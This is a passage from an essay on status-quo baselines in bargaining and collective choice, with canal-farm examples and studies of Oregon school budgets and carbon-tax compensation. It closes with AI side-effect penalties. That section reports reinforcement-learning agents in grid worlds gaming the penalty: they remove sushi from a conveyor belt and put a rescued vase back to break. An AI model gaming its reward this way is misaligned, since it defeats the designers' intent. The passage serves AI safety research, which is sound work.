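- If delay is the only cost, d is (5,5) and they split the total (10,10). Farm 1's threat to leave has no effect, because it would be giving up 10 to get 8. If it could get 12 elsewhere, farm 2 would have to match that, and the split would be (12,8).
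- If the talks may collapse at random, d is (8,5) and the split is (11.5, 8.5). Farm 1's alternative now helps it even though it would never choose to leave.

An alternative that a party can take at any time therefore sets a minimum for what that party receives, but doesn't change the starting point from which the parties divide their gains. Similarly, in Ray and Vohra's (2024) theory of coalitions, what a subgroup could obtain alone constrains the agreement, but nobody subtracts it from the payoffs before multiplying them. If farms 2 and 3 could secure 14 points together, they would still receive only the 14.67 that an equal split of 22 gives them. If they could secure 15.5, they would each receive 7.75 and farm 1 would receive 6.5.

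Most groups that use a no-op are like the farms that keep arguing. The association rejects a plan, runs the canal as before, and meets again next year. The baseline is then the existing schedule, and what would happen if the association dissolved only sets a minimum for each farm. The effects of dissolution matter much more if members think one more rejection could end the association.

The parties can also create the risk of a breakdown themselves. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always makes a breakdown more likely. Identical players split the money equally, and a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share. Rasmusen also notes that there is no standard model of bargaining among more than two people. Nash's formula applies to three farms, but we should be less confident that three real farmers would reach its answer.

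### Fallbacks that parties choose

Sometimes the fallback is what the parties would do if they did not coordinate. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who divides her confidence equally between a theory that favours more births and one that opposes all births. If she spends half of her savings according to each theory, one half funds fertility treatment, the other half funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories rank spending all of it on mosquito nets above this outcome, so the nets are a Pareto improvement when uncoordinated spending is the fallback.

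A party that knows this may prepare a more damaging fallback. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats:

1. Each party commits itself to an action that it will carry out if the talks fail.
2. The two actions together determine the disagreement point.
3. Knowing the threats, each party demands a certain utility.
4. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If not, they carry out the threats.

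With transferable utility, each party gets half the total plus half the amount by which its fallback exceeds the other party's. It should therefore choose the threat that makes this difference as large as possible. Suppose two farms can share 20 points and would each get 5 if they carried on as usual. Farm 1 could block the canal, which would lower its own fallback by 2 points and farm 2's by 4. Farm 2 could shut down the shared pump, which would lower its own fallback by 1 point and farm 1's by 3. The table shows the fallback for each pair of threats and the resulting agreement.

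| | Farm 2 carries on | Farm 2 shuts the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Farm 1 carries on | (5,5), then (10,10) | (2,4), then (9,11) |
| Farm 1 blocks the canal | (3,1), then (11,9) | (0,0), then (10,10) |

Whatever farm 2 does, farm 1 gets one more point by threatening to block the canal, although a blockade would hurt farm 1. Farm 2 has the same reason to threaten to shut the pump. When both farms make their threats, they agree on the same division as they would have without the threats, but if the talks fail, they get (0,0) instead of (5,5).

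The theory's weak point is its assumption that the parties will carry out their threats. Once the talks have failed, farm 1 would rather not lose two more points by blocking the canal, and farm 2 knows it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for them than in Nash's one-off game. Neighbours who share a canal for decades are closer to the repeated case. The theory also needs a stable pair of threats to exist. Tesfatsion (1975), in *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions*, gives conditions under which one does even if the parties can't randomise.

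Nash's theory also explains why farm 1 might announce a blockade to shift a forecast baseline, even if the blockade would be expensive. A random dictator baseline can be open to threats too, because a stakeholder may announce that it would choose something terrible if it won the draw.

### Who gains from a bad default

A party that controls the proposal can profit from a terrible fallback, even if it did nothing to cause it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes on public budgets in which an official, the agenda setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law, called the reversion. The setter wants the largest budget that a majority will accept.

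Suppose the median voter would like a school to spend $1,000 per pupil and dislikes a shortfall as much as an excess of the same size. If the reversion is $800, she will accept up to $1,200. If it is $500, she will accept up to $1,500, and if it is zero, which would close the school, she will accept up to $2,000. The further the reversion falls below $1,000, the larger the budget the setter can pass. If the reversion is $1,000 or more, the setter cannot pass any increase.

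Romer and Rosenthal prove that as long as the reversion is below the median voter's favourite level, lowering it never lowers the budget that passes, and may raise it. They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge in a community of three voters. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending the voters will approve for a new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the condition of the old one, provided the new one is worth building at all. When the old bridge is bad enough, the approved plan is so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one, but they vote for it because the department offers no other plan.

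The Pareto rule does not prevent this, because an expensive bridge that every voter slightly prefers to a ruin is a Pareto improvement. Requiring everyone's consent would limit the department to what the most reluctant voter accepts, but she too will accept a more expensive bridge as the old one gets worse. A group can protect itself by improving the default or by letting others make proposals too.

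Romer and Rosenthal argue that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the officials then can't threaten to close the service. They also warn about zero-base budgeting, a reform then under discussion in Congress that would have required agencies to justify their programmes from scratch every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but a zero reversion could strengthen an agency whose work Congress did not want to lose.

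### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts offered a good test because their reversions were very different, for reasons that had little to do with their current officials. The state constitution limited how much each district could spend without voters' approval. This limit, the district's reversion, grew by 6% a year from a base linked to its spending in 1916. In many districts the reversion was too low to keep the schools open, and some closed schools for several months after voters rejected the budget.

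Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 of these districts in the 1971–72 school year, when the average first proposal was $957 per student. After allowing for family income, the local tax price and the number of students per household, they estimated that the threat of closure began at a reversion of about $211 per student. Districts just below that threshold proposed 14.3% more spending than districts just above it.

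This supports the claim that setters exploit the threat of closure, but other results fit the simple model less well. Above the threshold, a 10% higher reversion went with proposals about 1.8% higher, whereas the basic theory predicts lower ones. Ladha and colleagues point out that the theory makes no clear prediction once setters are unsure who will vote. Setters also misjudged the voters fairly often. 69 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and four needed four. After a defeat, officials mostly proposed much the same figure again. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 repeated their proposal exactly and three raised it.

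The study also found that voters acted as if they did not know about state aid. The aid averaged $229 per student and counted towards the reversion, so most districts that seemed to face closure would have been above the threshold if voters had taken it into account. Officials could exploit voters' belief that the fallback was worse than it was. A group that applies the Pareto rule is vulnerable to the same mistake, because members who are too pessimistic about the no-op will accept proposals that leave them worse off than doing nothing would.

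Districts with low reversions might differ from others in ways the study could not measure, so a change in the rule within the same state is useful evidence. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that set the reversion at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to use the reversion as a threat.

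The effect seems to depend on the size of the district. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that large districts relied on low reversions to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar pattern in 544 New York districts in 1975–76, where large districts behaved more like budget maximisers and small ones proposed spending closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps voters in a small district find it easier to press officials for a different proposal.

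### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's baseline

Under Oregon's safety net, a budget that passed in one year became the minimum for the next, so voters who approved a temporary increase also weakened their position in the following vote.

Suppose two farms must agree on any change to the amount of water they release from a reservoir. The release is currently low. This year is dry, and a high release would give farm 1 three extra points and farm 2 one. Next year will be normal, and a high release would then give farm 1 one extra point and take three points from farm 2.

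If the release automatically returns to low at the end of the year, both farms will agree to raise it now, and farm 2 will block another high release next year. But if the release stays high until both agree to lower it, farm 1 will refuse to lower it. Farm 2 would then gain one point this year and lose three the next, so it vetoes the high release now, even though both farms would benefit from it this year.

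Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse bargaining in which preferences change over time and each agreement becomes the next status quo. The players disagree more often than they would if an outside rule fixed the status quo, and under certain conditions they never reach an agreement. If they are patient enough, this can happen even when their preferences are almost identical.

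Even nearly identical players can deadlock. Tomorrow's status quo matters only if the players disagree tomorrow, since otherwise they will just change it. So when they vote today, each wants a status quo that will favour her side in those future disagreements. This makes them disagree more today. They can also expect more disagreement tomorrow, which makes the status quo matter even more. Dziuda and Loeper argue that in a legislature this can lead to polarisation and explain why members react slowly to economic shocks.

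An expiry date avoids this deadlock, because farm 2 can accept the measure for one year without giving up its veto over the next. But renewals can give individual members leverage, as they gave individual governments over the European sanctions on Russia. An indefinite measure removes that leverage but gives members more reason to resist it in the first place. An expiry date works best for measures whose loss would not be a disaster.

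### A baseline nobody can move

These problems are a reason to use a baseline that no party can influence. If the association fixes the baseline at (5,5,5) before talks begin and keeps it there, farm 1 gains nothing by threatening a blockade. Farm 2 can accept a high release in a dry year without changing what counts as a loss the next year. Nobody has a reason to spend resources on a better bargaining position either. With a movable baseline, farm 1 would give up almost two points to build a well that raised its fallback from 5 to 8, because its share of the 22 points would rise by two. If the farms then agreed to share the canal, farm 1 might never use the well.

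A baseline should be tolerable as well as fixed, at least if one party controls the proposals and the group gets the baseline when it rejects them. Oregon's officials could not change a reversion that dated back to 1916, but they benefited from it because it had become so low.

A fixed baseline may also differ from what the members can actually get. If farm 1 already has the well and could leave with 8 points, it will not accept 7.33 just because its official fallback is 5. The others would have to give it at least 8, which makes the split (8, 7, 7). That is still better for them than (9.33, 6.33, 6.33), so the fixed baseline limits farm 1's advantage without eliminating it. The association can ignore the well completely only if farm 1 cannot leave.

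A fixed baseline can also become unreachable. If a drought reduced the best possible total to 14 points, no division could give each of the three farms 5. The association could reduce this risk by tying the baseline to something outside everyone's control, such as the flow of the river. It would still have to agree on the formula, and each farm would argue for the one that favoured it, but they would have that argument only once, ideally before they knew which plans would come up.

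Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that a society that gives any status quo a privileged position may never learn whether an innovation would have been better. He explores whether groups could learn by diversifying, giving some people the new treatment while others keep the old one. The association might reroute one stretch of the canal for a season and measure the effects. A farmer who fears the new route could agree to this more easily if the trial did not change the farm's baseline.

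## Ways to act when every option harms someone

The canal association can run a trial season to learn what a new route does, but each of A, B and C would still lower one farm from 5 to 4. To adopt any of them, the association has to change the plan so that nobody loses, or relax the Pareto rule to permit some losses.

### Paying the losers

Option B is worth (4,9,9). If farms 2 and 3 each pay 1.5 points to farm 1, the result is (7, 7.5, 7.5), which is a Pareto improvement on (5,5,5). The association keeps the same rule and adds "B with payments" to its options. This can work whenever the winners gain more than the losers lose and have a way to pay them.

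Climate policy is a harder case because most of the people who benefit are not yet alive. *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) models a carbon tax in a world of overlapping generations that care only about themselves. Without transfers between generations, the tax makes current generations up to 0.84% worse off and future ones up to 7.54% better off, measured by the equivalent change in consumption. With transfers, every generation gains 0.73%. Early generations receive up to 1.2% of their lifetime consumption, and later ones pay up to 8.1% of theirs.

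Future generations can pay people alive today through debt. An international body could issue bonds, hand out the money now, and leave later taxpayers to service the debt. VoxEU's *Economists have needlessly produced climate war* presents this as a bribe. In an imaginary speech, the activist Greta Thunberg offers to let today's adults cut their other taxes if they tax carbon.

*Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger model, which has 18 regions and assumes severe climate damage. The best policy in the model makes everyone in every region and generation 4.3% better off than under business as usual, the baseline in which nobody taxes carbon.

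The payments in this model are hard to defend as fair. Climate change hurts India the most, so India gains the most from preventing it and has to pay the most. Indians born after 2200 would pay about 40% of their lifetime consumption. The largest payments, around 15% of lifetime consumption, would go to current and near-term generations in Russia, Eastern Europe and former Soviet Central Asia, because their industries use a lot of fossil fuel. These results follow from the choice of baseline. An entitlement baseline that gave people a right to a climate undamaged by others could reverse many of the payments.

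Everyone can gain relative to the business-as-usual baseline without such extreme bills. Kotlikoff and colleagues also tried capping every generation's net payment at 10% of its lifetime consumption. Everyone still gained at least 4.0%, and one future Indian generation gained 35.6%. Most of the burden on India came from requiring everyone to gain by the same percentage, which the Pareto rule does not do.

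Enforcement is a more serious problem because later generations may refuse to service the debt once the climate is safer, and people who expect this won't buy the bonds. The members' uniform gain would also be about 60% lower if China alone stayed out.

How much welfare is lost by protecting everyone also depends on which payments are possible. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) studies a carbon tax whose revenue goes only to people alive when the government collects it. A tax chosen to maximise social welfare increased that welfare by 1.6%, but the first generations lost up to 5%. When no generation was allowed to lose, the gain fell to 0.42%, and a more complicated tax formula raised it only to 0.45%. Because later generations can't pay earlier ones in this model, protecting today's people means taxing carbon much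 less.

Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, warn that the costs of paying compensation, including transaction costs, can be large. In the canal example, the winners under B gain eight points and the loser, farm 1, needs only one, so they could still compensate it even if seven-eighths of their payment were lost to these costs. If a project had a smaller surplus, such losses might leave too little to compensate the losers. In a large group, people also have reasons to misreport what they gain or lose.

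### Compensation that nobody pays

In the 1930s economists proposed a test that avoids these drawbacks. Very few policies passed the strict Pareto test, and according to Interfluidity's *Welfare economics*, even the classic case for free trade failed it. John Hicks feared that so much caution would lead to "the euthanasia of our science". He and Nicholas Kaldor suggested that a reform is desirable if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, without requiring them to do so. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he thought that compensating the landowners was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

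A, B and C all pass this test, because in each case the winners gain at least six points and the loser loses one. If the farms can transfer points one for one, an option passes exactly when it raises the total. In practice the payments would be in goods or money, and a rich farm can offer more money than a poor one for the same improvement in its life.

The test can also contradict itself by approving both a move and its reversal, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a small example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which two farming households would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

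| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Household 2 | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

After the project, household 2 could give household 1 a unit of cotton. Household 1 would then have one of each crop, which it prefers to its original two wheat, and household 2 would have one cotton, as it did before. So the project passes. But undoing the project also passes. Household 1 would have two wheat again and could give one to household 2, which would then have one of each crop and prefer that to the two cotton it has under the project. Household 1 would be left with one wheat, the same as under the project.

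Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes and the reverse change fails. Paul Samuelson thought this was still too weak, because it depends on how the goods happen to be distributed in the two situations. He wanted to compare every distribution possible in one situation with every distribution possible in the other.

Just and colleagues argue that reversals are rarely a problem in practice. When the available technology stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, which people want less of as they get richer. When technology changes, a reversal can also happen if the new technology is better for producing some combinations of goods and worse for others. Most public investments don't meet either condition. Reversals also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers.

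The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, however, describes a problem with the usual way of applying the test, which is to add up people's gains and losses in money. Even when the total quantities of goods stay fixed, these sums can favour both a move and its reversal if relative prices change. A new canal route is unlikely to affect the market price of wheat, so the association need not worry much about this. But repealing the Corn Laws was meant to change the price of bread, so the money totals are harder to trust in that case.

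According to Lozada (2021), a change that increases the quantities of goods can pass Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose one person wants only wheat, another wants only cotton, and each has two units of what they want. A reform replaces these with three units of cotton for the wheat-lover and three units of wheat for the cotton-lover. If they can't trade, neither has anything they want, but the reform passes because a redistribution could make both better off than before.

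Even when the test gives a consistent answer, farm 1 still ends up with 4 under B. It doesn't help the farm that the others could have paid it. A common defence of the test is that gains and losses will roughly even out over many decisions, and everyone will do better in the long run. This is plausible if different people lose each time, but the test doesn't check whether they do.

### Packages

A group can even out gains and losses by deciding several things at once. Suppose the valley has three canals, each with its own plan. Compared with doing nothing, the plans change the farms' utilities by (4,3,−1), (−1,4,4) and (3,−1,3), just as A, B and C do, and the effects add up. Each plan alone fails the Pareto test because it harms one farm, but any two together pass. Adopting all three leaves every farm six points better off.

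Packages are especially useful in large groups. Suppose 100 people consider a plan that gives each of them, independently, a 90% chance of gaining two points and a 10% chance of losing three. The chance that it harms nobody is about 0.003%. If the group instead combines ten such plans whose effects are independent, a person loses overall only if she loses from at least five of them, which has a probability of about 0.16%. The package therefore has an 85% chance of harming none of the 100 people. But if the same people lose from every plan, combining the plans only adds to their losses.

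Whoever writes the package can also exploit it. Suppose farm 1 proposes all three canals and adds a private road worth (5,−3,−3). The package is then worth (11,3,3) more than doing nothing, so it passes, although the road lowers the total and halves the other farms' gains. The other farms can protect themselves if they can propose the same package without the road, as with the agenda setters who exploited a bad default.

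Vetoes also become more powerful when plans are combined into a package. The liberum veto was so destructive partly because an objection to one law cancelled all the others. If the association carries out the plans one after another, a farm that benefits from the first may try to stop the next. A binding agreement to carry out the whole package would prevent this.

Members can also agree on a procedure for future decisions instead of a list of plans. For example, the three farms might unanimously accept majority rule for the next ten years, because each expects to win more often than it loses. The agreement is an improvement for all of them when they sign, but after ten years one may find that it ended up worse off.

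### Lotteries

The association could also choose among A, B and C by lot, with equal chances. Each farm's expected utility would then be 7, compared with 5 from doing nothing. If the utilities are cardinal in Harsanyi's sense, they already reflect each farmer's attitude to risk, so all three farmers prefer the draw to doing nothing.

The lottery is a Pareto improvement when judged before the draw (ex ante), but never when judged after it (ex post), because every result leaves one farm at 4. Economists also recognise an interim stage, when each person has learned something about her own situation but not about everyone else's. A farmer who learns that her land would flood under A may reject a lottery she would have accepted before.

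Defenders of the ex ante view point out that everyone wants the draw. Forbidding it to protect the loser would go against that farmer's own wishes, whoever that turns out to be. A critic can reply that the association knows it will harm somebody, and that not knowing whom does not make the harm smaller. The same disagreement arises over the button that kills one randomly chosen person and saves another.

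I think the ex ante view is more convincing for the canal, where the loss is small and the farmers can consent to the risk themselves. Their consent matters because improving everyone's prospects doesn't entitle an official to impose a lottery. But the argument works only if the draw is final. If farm 3 can veto A after it is drawn, the association will be back at the no-op.

Ex ante agreement is also less persuasive when people disagree about the odds. Suppose a plan takes one point from each of two farms. It also moves four points from farm 2 to farm 1 in a wet year, and from farm 1 to farm 2 in a dry year. Farm 1 is 90% sure the year will be wet, and farm 2 is 90% sure it will be dry. Each expects to gain 2.2 points, so both accept. But together they lose two points whatever the weather. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. A draw with known odds avoids the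 problem.

The distinction also matters for policy models. Kübler and colleagues judge each generation by its expected utility at the start, so their tax improves the prospects of everyone born in a given period, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be better off in every climate and technology outcome.

### Small losses and small minorities

If the association ignores losses of one point or less, A, B and C all pass. This has the same effect as lowering the baseline to (4,4,4), which here is also the anti-utopia point. The group gives up very little protection on any one decision and may gain a lot.

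Small losses can add up, however. Suppose each of three plans takes one point from a different farm and gives 0.4 to each of the other two. Each plan is within the tolerance, but after all three, every farm is 0.2 points worse off. If the association measured from the original baseline instead of resetting it after each decision, these three plans would still pass, because no farm is ever more than one point below where it began. But a fourth similar plan would fail, because it would leave one farm 1.2 points down. This limits each farm's total loss to one point, although it doesn't prevent a smaller loss for everyone. The tolerance also needs a unit, such as litres of water or dollars, that a farm cannot rescale to make a small loss look large.

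A supermajority rule limits how many people a plan can harm, but not how badly. If a plan has a 10% chance of harming each person in a group of 50, independently of the others, it harms at most five people 62% of the time, but harms nobody only 0.5% of the time. So if people vote for whatever doesn't harm them, the plan is much more likely to pass when it needs 90% support than when it needs 100%. But the 90% rule also lets 45 people take everything from the other five. A group could limit both the number of people harmed and the size of their losses, for example by letting a plan pass if at most five people lose and nobody loses more than a fixed amount.

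Relaxing unanimity even slightly can also make a group's judgements inconsistent. Suppose three farms must choose between outcomes that give them (3,2,1), (2,1,3) and (1,3,2). Two of the three prefer the first to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. The same kind of cycle can occur in a group of any size that requires all but one member to agree.

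Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proved that cycles can arise even if nobody objects. He considers the seemingly harmless principle that x is better than y if everyone except one person prefers x to y and the last person doesn't prefer y. She may be unable to compare the two, perhaps because she would exist in only one of them. His proof gives the following pattern for three possible people, where a dash means the person does not exist.

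| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Each state from 1 to 5 is better than the next, because two people do better in it and the third cannot compare the two states. But state 6 is also better than state 1, because persons 2 and 3 get 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 1. The same cycle can occur even if the same people exist in every state, if they cannot say whether they would rather be scholars or artists.

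A group that compares every option with one fixed baseline won't cycle like this, because it never compares the other options with each other. But if it updates the baseline after each decision, it could move from state 6 to state 5, then up the table to state 1 and back to state 6, with two people in favour of every step and nobody against.

Sakamoto considers several solutions and finds that all of them have drawbacks. Giving non-existence a fixed value makes every state comparable, but some values may favour a huge population of people with poor lives over a smaller and happier one. Leaving some states unranked effectively gives a veto to people who have no preference. This may be acceptable for the canal association, which can ask an undecided farmer to think again, but it is much less practical for climate policy, which affects who will be born.

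Sometimes unanimity voting is what blocks a good plan, and the group can pass it without permitting any harm. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) propose letting each voter consent, dissent or veto. A reform passes if enough people consent, usually a majority, and nobody vetoes it.

They illustrate the advantage with three people deciding on a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad for all of them. Each person privately sees evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. If the three could pool their evidence, they should adopt the reform when at least two have favourable evidence.

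When three people vote under ordinary unanimity, someone with unfavourable evidence about a reform knows that her vote matters only if the other two vote yes. Their support would suggest that the reform is good, so she sometimes votes yes against her own evidence. At other times she votes no and blocks a reform that the other two have good reason to support. If voters can choose between yes, no and a veto, she can vote no and let the majority decide. Anyone who would be hurt by the reform regardless of the evidence can still veto it.

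Bouton and colleagues report success rates of about 88% under unanimity and 100% with the extra choice. These figures appear to be relative to the best that three people could do with such unreliable evidence. Working through the example shows that the group picks what turns out to be the better option about 65% of the time under unanimity and 74% with the extra choice.

The proposal helps most when members share a goal and can't easily exchange honest information before voting. It would not help with A, B or C, because in each case the farm that loses would use its veto. It also would not stop someone from threatening a veto to get a better deal, because the model doesn't include bargaining.

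### Preferences that do not count

A stakeholder may object to a plan that takes nothing from them. Suppose plan B leaves farm 1's harvest unchanged, but the farm's owner values the result at 4 instead of 5 because he resents his neighbours' success. If the association ignores his resentment, B is worth (5,9,9) and passes.

Harsanyi wanted social choices to rest on people's own preferences, but he supported excluding antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards a person doesn't require helping him hurt someone else. On this view, the resentful farmer's wish to see his neighbours fail is ignored, while his other interests, such as his harvest, count as much as anyone's.

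Preferences about other people can cause trouble even without malice. Amartya Sen's paradox of the Paretian liberal (1970) involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

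A liberal would let each man decide about his own reading. It is then better for Lewd to read the book than for nobody to read it, and better for nobody to read it than for Prude to read it. But both men would prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd. These three judgements form a cycle, so we have to give up either the liberal principle or the principle that an option is better if everyone prefers it.

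Under the Pareto rule, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is that no one reads the book, no change is allowed because Prude objects to both alternatives. His disapproval of Lewd's reading is enough to stop Lewd from reading. If the baseline is that Lewd reads the book, having Prude read it instead is a Pareto improvement, although neither man would choose that for his own sake. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Lewd reads the book on either baseline. When no one is reading it, Lewd may start because Prude loses nothing. When Lewd is already reading it, having Prude read it instead is rejected because both men would lose.

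Some critics answer Sen that the two men could sign a contract requiring Prude to read the book and Lewd not to. Prude would then be using his right to decide, not losing it. This is a good reply if both men are free to refuse, but it doesn't justify a planner making the exchange for them just because their preferences suggest they would agree.

Someone still has to decide which preferences to exclude. If a majority decides, it can take away a minority's veto by calling the minority's objections envious. If the decision must be unanimous, the envious person can block the exclusion. Motives are also hard to identify. The owner of farm 1 may resent his neighbours' larger harvest because it will lower the price of his own, which is a real loss. He may also think the plan is unfair, and a complaint about unfairness can sound like envy. Once he knows that resentment doesn't count, he has a reason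 to claim that the plan will damage his crops.

A group can reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on which interests count, such as water, income and safety, instead of judging people's motives case by case. The list will leave out something that somebody sincerely values, such as the look of the valley or a neighbour's welfare. Some proposals for powerful AI also limit the influence of hostile preferences, which raises the same question of who decides what counts.

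### Looking for a better proposal

The association could keep the Pareto rule exactly as it is if someone thought of option D, worth (6,6,6). Elkind, Grossi and colleagues (2020), in *United for Change*, modelled how people might find popular proposals through deliberation. Each person and each proposal is a point in a space, and so is the status quo. A person approves a proposal if it is closer to her than the status quo is. People form coalitions around proposals that they approve, and they prefer to be in a larger coalition. They can regroup in four ways:

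- One person can leave her coalition for another that is at least as large.
- A whole coalition can adopt another coalition's proposal.
- Two coalitions can merge behind a new proposal that all their members approve.
- Members of several coalitions can form a larger one around a compromise and leave dissenters behind.

All of these processes eventually stop, the first three within n² steps in a group of n people, but they may stop before anyone has found the most popular proposal. If the proposals lie on a line, like possible tax rates, coalitions can always find it by adopting each other's proposals. In two or more dimensions even merging can fail, but compromises between two coalitions always succeed if people can propose any point in the space. If the proposals are packages of yes-or-no decisions, compromises may need to involve many coalitions at once.

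Success here means finding a proposal with the most support, which may be well short of unanimity. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2022) addresses the separate question of whether a proposal exists that everyone approves, and shows that this is easy to answer when people can propose any point in ordinary space. Such a proposal exists exactly when a line through the status quo (or a plane, in three dimensions) leaves everyone's ideal point on the same side.

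Suppose three farms are deciding where to move a sluice gate. Farm 1 wants it one kilometre north of its present place, farm 2 one kilometre east, and farm 3 one kilometre north and one kilometre west. Moving it 0.4 kilometres north and 0.2 east would bring it closer to all three ideal places, reducing the distances from 1, 1 and 1.41 kilometres to 0.63, 0.89 and 1.34. But if farm 2 wanted the gate one kilometre south, no move could bring it closer to both farm 1's and farm 2's ideal places.

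Yes-or-no decisions are much harder. Suppose there are three possible reforms, and each farm wants a different two of them. Adopting all three brings every farm closer to what it wants, because each farm likes two of the changes and dislikes one. Checking all seven combinations of three reforms is easy, but 30 reforms have more than a billion combinations. Elkind and colleagues prove that deciding whether any combination would satisfy everyone is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. The search is manageable if there are few people or few decisions. Deliberation can also take exponentially many steps, even when every step is a compromise between two coalitions.

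The model assumes that people honestly report which proposals they prefer to the status quo and don't hold out for something better, as farm 1 might in a unanimity vote on D.

Elkind and colleagues suggest that AI tools could help participants look for proposals with wider support. A group does not need to trust such a tool much, because checking a proposal is far easier than finding one. The group can ask each member whether the proposal is better than the baseline, although members still need to understand what they are accepting.

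## The no-op in AI agents and AI training

Engineers who use inaction as a baseline for a machine have to define it in advance, precisely enough for a computer to calculate, whereas the canal association's members can decide to do nothing and argue later about what that means. AI researchers have used such baselines to discourage agents from causing damage while they carry out a task, and to train models on several objectives without making them worse at any.

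### Three baselines for side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If it earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase that stands in the way, because the vase doesn't affect its reward. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers in the late 2010s looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

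Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty at every step. The agent receives

r − β × d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the environment after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state and d measures the difference between them. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward is large enough, so the penalty doesn't work like a veto under the Pareto rule.

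The baseline state can be any of the following:

- **Starting state:** the environment as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the environment as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the environment as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

The starting state corresponds to the canal association's frozen present, and inaction to its forecast. Stepwise inaction is a forecast that restarts at every step.

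Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But if the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, agents with this baseline and the paper's preferred measure of difference scored 0, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

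In another grid world, the belt carries a vase, which will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for taking the vase off. If the baseline is the agent doing nothing from the start, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized while the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. These agents also scored 0, compared with 0.98 for agents with no penalty.

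Stepwise inaction solves both problems. The customer would eat the sushi if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, because the rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures, one that starts after the agent's action and one that starts after a no-op, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The penalty depends on how the two futures differ. This requires a model that can predict the environment, just as the canal association needs a forecast of the silt.

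A baseline that restarts at every step also includes any damage the agent has already done. Once the agent has broken a vase and been penalized, the vase is broken in the baseline too, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to repair it.

### Attainable utility preservation

The researchers also had to decide what counts as a difference. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. A simpler measure, whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, would penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone.

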